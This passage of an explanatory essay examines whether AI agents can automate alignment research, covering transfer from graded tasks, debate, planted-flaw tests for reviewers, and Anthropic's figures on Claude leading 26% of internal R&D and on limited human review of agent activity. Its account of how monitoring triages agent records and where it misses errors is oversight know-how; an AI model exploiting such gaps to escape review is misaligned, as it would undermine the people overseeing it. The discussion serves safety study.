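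The other 140 hours go into deciding whether the argument covers the right dangers. If somebody has to spend those hours before writing the rules for a new model, the agent saves none of them. That work can be reused only if the same questions apply to the next model. In February 2026 the main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, but by the August report it was whether newer models had crossed a warning threshold. So rules about evidence can last much longer than rules for a particular level of ability, which may last only a few months.

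Companies can also learn that a reviewer always looks for an answer option below 1% in a survey, and add one without making their employees' estimates more accurate. METR doubted those estimates too, because its earlier experiments with programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work. An agent could easily check the question's wording, but not whether the employees knew the answer.

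### Carrying skill over from scored tasks

Agents that practise on research with scores may also become good at research without them, in which case nobody would need to encode the judgement. Carlsmith suggests testing this by training a model on easy physics problems, seeing how well it handles harder ones that researchers can still grade, and using the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't. Some scored research skills have improved fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench in 2024 and had essentially mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing published work is a prerequisite for original research, but the answer is already known.

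Bowkis and colleagues object that if nobody can grade a task, nobody can measure how well a skill has carried over to it. They reject good writing as a counterexample because people can judge writing well enough to train models on it directly. Their example of a substitute task is predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that a model trained to do this will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

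Dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones could help. In a method called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person judges one disputed step instead of the whole case. Bowkis and colleagues expect some steps in a safety argument to remain matters of judgement. They also point out that debate was designed for chains of deduction, but a safety argument combines uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

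Researchers could measure some of these difficulties. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can grade but other people can't, and research completed after the model's training ended. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI work, without telling them, and see whether they catch the flaws. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. Somebody also has to think of each flaw before planting it, so catching the planted flaws wouldn't prove much about stranger mistakes. But if experienced researchers missed simple flaws, that would be good evidence they would also miss harder ones.

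Perhaps the most serious threat to the argument is that skill may carry over, which would make encoding unnecessary. Skill could also carry over without anyone being able to confirm it, and a company might then have an excellent automated researcher but no good reason to trust its safety assessments.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI already does a lot of research without people first writing down their judgement. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposes measuring how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

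IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude studied how each kind of task was done and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

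The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, an AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss, but the estimate covers AI development in general and doesn't show how much conceptual alignment research Claude leads. It also measures who did the work without assessing the quality of the judgement involved. Claude could lead hundreds of tasks in a project while a person made the one decision that determined whether the project was worth doing. Because Claude is both researcher and rater, both copies might overlook the same human contribution. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators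 access to its internal data to monitor such figures, which should help.

Supervising this much work has become a problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, but these tools are also scaffolds and take work to build.

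Anthropic's safety monitoring already leaves most of the reading to software. According to IT之家, automated systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of the highest-priority ones. If a review took half an hour, those 50 would take 25 hours, while all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, a full week's work for 1,250 people. Sorting by priority is sensible when software can recognise a dangerous action. But software may find nothing to flag in a research paper that rests on a mistaken assumption, so somebody with the right expertise still has to read it. Wilmers and colleagues find that Anthropic's hiring managers now emphasise judgement and autonomy more, relative to technical expertise in a particular field.
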